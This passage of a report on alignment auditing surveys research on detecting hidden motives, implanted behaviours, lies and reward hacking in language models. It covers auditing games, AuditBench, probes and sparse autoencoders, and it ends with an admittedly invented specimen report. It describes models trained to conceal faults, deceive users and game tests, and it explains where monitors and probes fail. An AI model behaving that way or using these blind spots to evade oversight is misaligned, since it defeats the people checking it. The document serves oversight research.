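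The result can't show how much the weights helped, because the losing team had neither the weights nor the training data. The data helped greatly because it included documents that described the whole scheme. Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE may have been a complicated way to search the training data. If so, the game is at least as strong evidence for giving auditors training data as for giving them activations.

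How much an auditor can learn from a model's outputs alone depends on the fault. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that only talked with test models, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough in another game, which used models that deliberately underperform.

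### The same target without its training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the Haiku 3.5 target again, this time with a natural language autoencoder, the decoder that Anthropic used to look for silent evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers trained the decoder on general text that did not include the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the target and so inherited whatever the target had learned from them.

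An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with the decoder and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. SAEs did not reliably help. This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a motive that conversation almost never reveals, although the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs.

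The people who built the decoder also designed the test, and one of their decisions favoured the decoder. They found that their automatic grader gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause that credited such evidence. This may well have been a correction, since they had checked the grader against their own judgement of 22 reports. But the result depends partly on how much a reader should trust a decoder's description, which is itself in dispute.

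The decoder's success also depended on which layer it read, and an auditor would have to choose that layer without knowing in advance which would work. The successful version read a layer just before the middle of the model. Versions that read a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual preferences but never mentioned reward models. The decoder mostly helped the agent connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

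Searching the right documents worked better still. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately, and the decoder didn't improve their results. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the fault to come from. The decoder raised the success rate for these agents.

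### AuditBench

Testing a single target reveals little about other faults, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of training methods. The researchers implanted the behaviour by training some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that showed them evasive answers to copy or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

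The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three other techniques made no difference by themselves: writing the first words of the target's answer, having the target write the user's next message, and having it continue raw text with no chat formatting. They became the best tools in the study when a second model automatically wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The agent then succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs with raw text completion, 53.2 per cent when the target wrote the user's message, and 51.6 per cent when the target's answer was started for it. None of these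 techniques involves activations. They do need more than an ordinary chat window, so an auditor might have to ask the developer for them.

None of the five white-box tools did as well. The best were an activation oracle, which is a decoder that answers questions about activations, and a kind of steering that pushes the target towards confessing. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. How much a tool helped depended heavily on the target's training:

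| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone | Automated text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | About the same, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

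Automated text completion did so well on the first two rows because those models learned their behaviour from documents, and a model asked to continue raw text tends to produce more of what it was trained on. The overall figure of 58.0 per cent therefore overstates how well the method works on models trained in other ways. No tool of either kind was much use on the hardest models, in the last row. Nobody knows which row most resembles a commercial model with a fault its developer did not intend, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

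### Clues that the agent did not use

Some tools gave the agent good evidence, but it still did not find the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE output included a strong hint, a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the cheating.

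Models steered towards honesty also often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents wasted effort on these false confessions. Agents also neglected helpful tools such as plain text completion, which they never used in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Automating the prompts fixed this, which suggests that part of the black-box tools' lead came from better engineering. White-box tools might gain from similar work, although the researchers had already filtered the SAE and oracle outputs for readability.

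When the agent did follow up a clue, the benefit could be large. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs using the activation oracle and in 15 using either of two automated black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from that.

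Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same clues, but there is little sign of that so far. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that tools such as activation oracles have not given auditing agents clear gains, and they described achieving such gains as an open challenge.

### When asking the model would have been enough

A tool for looking inside a model can also look useful because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando* (2026). To control for it, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.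 An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other kind of information, and had to predict the rest.

| Additional information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
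| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful and slightly misled the agent when it was not. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, helped in all three cases. Its advantage was larger when the agent only had to name the facts that mattered. For models with no trained explanation, it raised a combined score for correct and mistaken facts from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these two methods mostly reflected which fact the model was reading about, whereas gradients reflected whether the fact affected the decision.

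They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Adding W can improve accuracy by at most √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)), where I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If the tool's output only repeats what the auditor could already infer from the transcript, I is zero and so is the gain.

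Written reasoning makes a similar difference. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models. With black-box tools, it was more successful on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias in a larger share of their biased answers (correlation 0.79). Internal tools should therefore be most valuable for models that don't write out their reasons, and Jack Lindsey warns that models increasingly reason without writing. But the *Pando* results suggest that not every internal tool will help with such models.

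### Planted faults and natural ones

The experiments so far all used faults that researchers planted. If planting a fault leaves unusual traces in a model's activations, these experiments could make internal tools look more effective than they would be on faults that nobody planted.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on 61 small models. They implanted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Internal tools still identified the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method, which added the quirk during the model's original training instead of afterwards, often produced the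 models whose quirks were hardest to identify with these tools.

Quirks were even harder to identify after being copied from one model to another. The researchers trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones until the new models showed the quirk as often as the originals. An activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in the copies, against 41.1 per cent in the models that had learned it directly. An auditor who had tested the oracle only on models that learned the quirk directly would badly overestimate how well it works on the copies.

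The best results in that study came from comparing a model's activations with those of a version without the quirk. Auditors of a commercial model may have no such version. An embedded evaluator could compare successive checkpoints, but would not know which of them, if any, was free of the fault. The study's models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

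Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours that open models showed in response to ordinary prompts, rather than planting faults. They found the causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

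An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict, from a transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the test with agents from OpenAI and Google, and when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had helped invent the activation oracle or the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

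Their possible explanation for the earlier successes is that a planted fault often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an agent can find it by looking for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural fault, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

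Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the autoencoder's published successes, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool had returned 492. They found that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour. The autoencoder may still have saved Anthropic's researchers time by pointing them to the right guess.

Their test left out steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene might just run the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. It also covered only behaviours whose causes can be revealed by changing the prompt. Silent evaluation awareness may not be one of these, and the strongest internal evidence about it, Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from steering. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones.

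### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ask the broader question of how much access matters compared with an auditor's other resources, data and compute. Access ranges from the model's output alone, through the probabilities behind it, to more and more of its hidden layers. Data is the number of queries the auditor may make, and compute is the size of the probe, a small network that does the auditing. They train a probe for each combination of the three, measure its performance, and draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from low access and plenty of data to high access and little data, an auditor can use more data to make up for less access, or the reverse.

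The best mix of probe size, queries and access to internals depends on the task. For a fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with moderately large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. This supports Cathy O'Neil's view of bias audits, at least for simple systems. In another of their experiments, on whether a developer had swapped in false answers, access to internals mattered most.

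Access also mattered most for detecting lies. For this task, the probes were applied to four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from conversations with a hidden instruction to deceive the user about facts the model otherwise got right.

| Transcripts for training the probe | Hidden layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

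Adding one hidden layer thus helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so a company could give an auditor most of the benefit by exporting activations from one layer near the output. Results varied by model. With only the reply's text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra data could make up for missing layers.

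The advantage shrank when Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on new kinds of lie, in which models falsely denied knowing something dangerous, changed their answers under pressure, or lied about themselves in a game. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On changed answers, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More training data usually made the probes that read hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lie. These probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would explain why they did worse when models lied without one.

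An auditor rarely knows what kind of lie a model might tell, so 0.67 is probably the better estimate of how such a probe would perform in an audit. A report that gave only the 0.99 figure would be accurate but very misleading.

### What a positive or a clean result is worth

The value of a detector's result also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 1 per cent of models have a hidden fault, and an auditor can choose between two detectors. The first catches 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. The second catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 40 per cent. These rates are invented, but if each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for faulty and sound models, they correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.64, close to what the lie probes scored on familiar and new lies.

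If p is the share of models with the fault, s the share of faulty models that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is faulty is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). For 10,000 models, 100 of them faulty, the numbers are:

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound models flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 3,960 of 9,900 |
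| Chance of a fault after a positive result | 15% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a fault after a clean result | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A positive result from the first detector makes a fault 15 times as likely as before, but about 85 per cent of the models it flags are sound. A positive result therefore justifies a closer look, but is not enough on its own to justify withholding a model. A clean result is useful reassurance because it cuts the risk to about a tenth of its earlier level. The second detector barely changes the auditor's estimate either way, and auditors using it would have to investigate 4,020 models to find 60 faulty ones.

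If a second detector with the same error rates as the first also flags the model, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the chance of a fault rises from 15 to about 77 per cent.

The auditing games provide only half the data needed for this calculation. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and so did the target in the 2025 game, so the games show how often an auditor finds a fault that exists but not how often the same auditor would report one in a sound model. An agent required to make ten guesses will always report a fault, even if the model has none.

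### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Some faults are far more common than 1 in 100. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire looked for reward hacking, or gaming the score on a task, in three leading open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found cheating in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. It described cheating broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying remembered solutions, so a stricter definition might give lower rates.

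Goodfire built a detector by comparing the models' average activations on simple coding examples and finding a direction that accompanies cheating. The internet texts that activated this direction most strongly included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in use, and another about an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. This is decent evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, but it doesn't show that a model "knows" it is cheating in any stronger sense, or that the direction causes the cheating.

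Goodfire says that its probes catch cases missed by AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and that the probes work well on data outside their training set. The company sells interpretability software and promotes the probes as a way to monitor every training run, so it benefits if developers believe these claims. Before relying on them, an auditor should ask for the probes' false-alarm rate on an independent set of transcripts.

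The high rate of cheating makes a flag much more likely to be correct. If half of all attempts involve cheating, a flag from the first detector in the invented example would be correct about 95 per cent of the time. A clean result would be less reassuring, because there would still be an almost 10 per cent chance that the model had cheated.

A probe can be accurate without giving an auditor any new information. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment that trained a very small model on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the program that checked its answers. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching it for particular strings. The model learned only crude tricks, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler cheating by a large model.

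A probe may outperform an AI monitor partly because it is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared AI monitors with probes and with simple classifiers that count the words in a text. The probes and word counters did better than the AI monitors on six of nine tasks, even though the word counters don't use activations. To separate the effect of the training examples from the effect of reading activations, an auditor could train a word counter on the same examples as the probe and test both on kinds of cheating that the examples leave out.

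## Whether a second auditor would get the same result

A finding about a model's internals is more credible if a second auditor can reproduce it. The second auditor may get a different result by rerunning the same procedure, or by using another that looks just as reasonable. The finding may also hold only for the inputs or the model version that the first auditor used.

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. A simple probe is easy to refit, for example, but Goyal and colleagues saw the average AUROC of their lie probes fall from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie.

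### Running the same procedure again

Training an SAE starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each SAE learned about 32,000 features. The researchers paired the features of one SAE with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B.

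More runs helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had convincing labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

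Suppose a developer reports that a feature labelled "deception" stayed inactive during a test. A second auditor who trained a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find no such feature, and so could not check the report. If the developer shared its own SAE, the readings would match, but only because both used the same tool.

The problem is smaller for some SAE designs than for others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the older penalty on total feature activity than between newer "TopK" SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased as features were added.

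Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The SAEs were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose and the matching rule was looser, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

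The unstable features also mattered less. Removing them barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. They rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided one region in different ways.

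Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs and built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often. The new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. An auditor could do something similar, or at least state how often each feature cited in a report reappears across seeds. Either would require training several SAEs instead of one, and nobody has shown that the results for GPT-2 carry over to a leading model.

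Circuits, the maps of components that matter for a task, vary too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three language models on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. They made 100 variants of each dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72 per cent of their connections.

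One cause is that a connection's importance changes from input to input. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With the fast approximations that researchers use on larger models, it often exceeded the mean. Researchers build a circuit by averaging these scores and keeping the connections above a cut-off, so a small change in the data can add or remove many connections.

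A linear probe depends much less on the random seed than an SAE does. With the usual penalty on large weights, the fitting problem has a single best solution, so the random starting point doesn't matter. Paulo and Belrose attribute an SAE's dependence on the seed to the many local optima in its training objective. Seeds still affect a probe by determining which examples go into its training set, but an auditor can record those examples and repeat the split exactly.

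### When reasonable methods disagree

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the circuit search, such as whether to combine scores by sum or by median. On one task, Llama 3.2 1B had to complete a range of years with a later year. One choice of settings gave a circuit that barely overlapped with the most typical circuit (Jaccard index 0.086). Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20 per cent of inputs, so an auditor could not have chosen between them on performance. The circuits overlapped more on a verb agreement task, where every circuit had a Jaccard index of at least 0.53.

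Better data might not settle such disagreements, because several explanations can fit a network perfectly. For a separate experiment in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same output, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, though examining the network's internals might.

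The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit's activations were consistent with, on average, about 536 ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, in 159 different arrangements altogether.

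Other small networks gave similar results. Fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one valid arrangement, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that language models, which learn many tasks, might have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

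The existence of other explanations matters more for some claims than for others. If an auditor reports that a probe flags a certain kind of prompt, it makes no difference that other probes would flag it too. But if the report attributes a refusal to the model's concern about harm, and an explanation based on its recognition of a test fits equally well, the auditor still doesn't know why the model refused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

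### Untrained networks as a negative control

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong if their method finds patterns wherever they apply it. The position paper takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

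An interpretability researcher can run the same kind of check on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so whatever the method finds there cannot be a learned mechanism. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features per SAE, then tried to predict from each label which words had activated the feature.

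In the largest model, the labels were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained network. The gap was wider in small models. When the researchers fed the network random noise in place of words, accuracy fell close to chance, so the scoring itself worked. The random copies probably scored well because they still pass on some structure from the text. Their features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while the trained network's features became more general in later layers. Measuring that generality could therefore distinguish trained from random networks when the standard score fails to.

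In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the model. They trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, but kept some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
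| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An auditor couldn't use these scores as evidence that ordinary SAEs learn something useful, though the results don't prove that they learn nothing useful. The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data containing 3,200 known features. The SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Nearly all of those were common features, while auditors often want the rare ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less consistent across seeds, so a more repeatable design isn't necessarily more accurate.

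A report should also compare a probe's score with the score of a probe trained the same way on a randomised network, not just with the 0.5 expected by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe trained on the activations of a randomised language model as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance.

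Some controls take very little extra work. For example, an auditor can refit a probe on shuffled labels using only the activations already on file. If the auditor does this 20 times, the real probe has a 1 in 21 chance of beating every shuffled version by luck, which is just under the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

### New inputs and later versions of the model

Circuits were more consistent across new inputs than the resampling results might suggest. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets for the same tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.790, and when they paraphrased the prompts it was 0.799. Resampling with replacement may have produced less consistent circuits partly because it leaves out, on average, more than a third of the original examples and repeats others. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index averages above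 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and the average circuit in their study falls well short of that.

There is much less evidence on whether a finding holds for later versions of a model. These studies did not follow a finding from one commercial release to the next. One reason for caution is that Szablewski and colleagues' activation decoder was much worse at identifying a quirk after they copied the quirk into new models that behaved the same way.

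When a developer updates a model, an auditor could run two quick checks, applying the old probe unchanged to the new model and fitting a new probe with the same data and settings. If only the new probe works, the information is still there but the model stores it differently, and any alarm based on the old probe needs replacing. If neither works, the original finding no longer applies.

### The dispute over neurons and features

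Auditors can avoid an SAE's dependence on its seed by studying neurons instead. A neuron is part of the model itself, so two auditors who examine neuron 2,760 in layer 28 are studying the same object. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each. Researchers developed SAEs to try to separate those concepts.

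Cammarata thinks that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function. His colleagues at Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In one open model, they kept the strongest 320 of every 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

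A fortnight later, researchers in an Anthropic programme reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B became active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer Saint John, and it added the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

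A model can be hard to explain even when its individual neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists every neuron involved would therefore get longer as models grow. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

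Neurons have not consistently outperformed other practical tools either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that neurons already had. If that holds generally, a finding about a neuron might still apply after a light update to the model, but not to a replacement model trained from scratch.

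Switching to neurons removes one source of variation between auditors, but they can still disagree about which neurons to examine and what to call them. In the example of the two Johns, an automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention the name. An auditor who relied on that description and one who looked at the neuron's output would give the neuron different labels.

### Whether a standard should name a method

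A standard written in 2024 might well have required a list of active SAE features. Since then, DeepMind's team has deprioritized SAE research, Anthropic has built decoders that describe activations in sentences, and researchers at two companies have argued for using neurons as the unit of description. Any unit that a standard names now could also fall out of favour before auditors learn to use it.

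It would be safer for a standard to prescribe tests and controls and let auditors choose the method. Internal-mechanism reports already have fields for controls and for the spread of results across repeated runs, and a standard could add one for performance on cases collected in a different way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly asks that every report state its controls, its uncertainty and the scope of its claim.

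The paper also shows how one rule could cover very different methods. It treats an explanation e as a simple model that predicts the answers to questions q about a network C. The explanation's error is the average gap between the predicted and true answers, L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))], where Sₑ(q) is the predicted answer and D measures the gap. For a probe, each question is which class an input belongs to. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is disabled. In both cases the auditor has to state which questions the explanation should answer and its error on them.

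However, controls can't be completely independent of the method. One control the paper suggests is rotating the activations at random, which scrambles individual neurons while keeping all the information. This helps check a claim about particular neurons but not a linear probe, since a probe refitted to the rotated activations would do just as well. Tests can also become outdated. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would have passed a standard that relied on the usual SAE scores.

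The most workable arrangement may be a short general standard with an annex for each method. Specialists could then revise one annex without changing the rest of the standard. Reports from different companies would be harder to compare, because each company could use a different tool. The standard should not apply to exploratory work. An auditor who browses features in search of leads doesn't need 20 controls until one of those leads becomes a finding.

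### A specimen report on a lie-detecting probe

The table below is a completed example of a report on an imaginary commercial model. The kinds of lie and the size of the training set follow Goyal and colleagues, who worked on open models. The other details and all the results are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Activations at layer 60 distinguish lies told under a hidden instruction from honest replies. The report makes no claim about what causes the lies | All |
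| Model version | Checkpoint of 3 November 2026, with a digital fingerprint of the weights file, the numerical precision and the full system prompt. Any change to the weights voids the result | The fingerprint, but not the weights |
| Layer | Layer 60 of 80, averaged over the tokens of the reply | "Three quarters of the way through" |
| Probe | Linear, with a penalty of 1.0 on squared weights | The recipe, but not the fitted weights |
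| Data split | 3,000 conversations for training, half of them lies; 2,000 honest ones for setting the threshold; 500 lies and 2,000 honest replies for testing. No question appears in two parts | Counts, selection rules and examples |
| Random seeds | 17 for generating replies, 0 for the main split, 1 to 9 for repeats | All |
| Threshold | 0.83, the score that flagged 1 per cent of the honest conversations set aside for this purpose. The auditor fixed it before testing | All |
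| Result | AUROC 0.99 (0.985 to 0.992 over ten splits). The probe caught 430 of 500 lies and flagged 24 of 2,000 honest replies | All, with the score of every test conversation |
| Controls | Shuffled labels, 20 times: AUROC 0.47 to 0.53. Network with random weights: 0.74. Word counts alone: 0.88. Honest replies under a hidden instruction to be honest: 45 of 500 flagged | All |
| Unseen cases | Denying dangerous knowledge: AUROC 0.80, 29 of 200 lies caught. Changing an answer under pressure: 0.52, 3 of 200. Lying in a game: 0.69, 12 of 200 | All |
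| Limits | English only. Nobody tested long conversations or the use of tools | All |
| Who ran it | Two named auditors with access through a controlled interface. The developer paid for computing and chose none of the conversations | All |

The main result looks excellent, but the rows beneath it support only a narrow claim. The probe flagged 9 per cent of honest replies when the model had a hidden instruction to be honest, compared with 1.2 per cent in the main test, so it seems to respond partly to hidden instructions and not only to lies. It caught only 44 of 600 lies, or about 7 per cent, when the lies were of kinds it had not seen. Where its AUROC was 0.69, it still missed 188 of 200 lies at this threshold.

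A second auditor could check the report in stages:

1. Confirm that the fingerprint matches the weights, run the stored conversations through the model and apply the original probe. The scores should agree almost exactly. If they don't, someone has used the wrong weights or processed the activations differently.
2. Refit the probe from the recipe and the seeds. A different result at this stage points to a setting that the report left out.
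3. Collect new conversations of the same kind and test the original probe on them.
4. Try another reasonable method, such as a different layer or a small neural network in place of the linear probe.

The auditors should agree beforehand on what counts as the same result. In the third stage, chance alone will cause some difference. If the probe caught 420 of 500 new lies instead of 430, the difference would be well within the range expected from chance. If it caught only 390, chance probably wouldn't explain the drop, and the auditors would need to look for a difference between the two sets of conversations.

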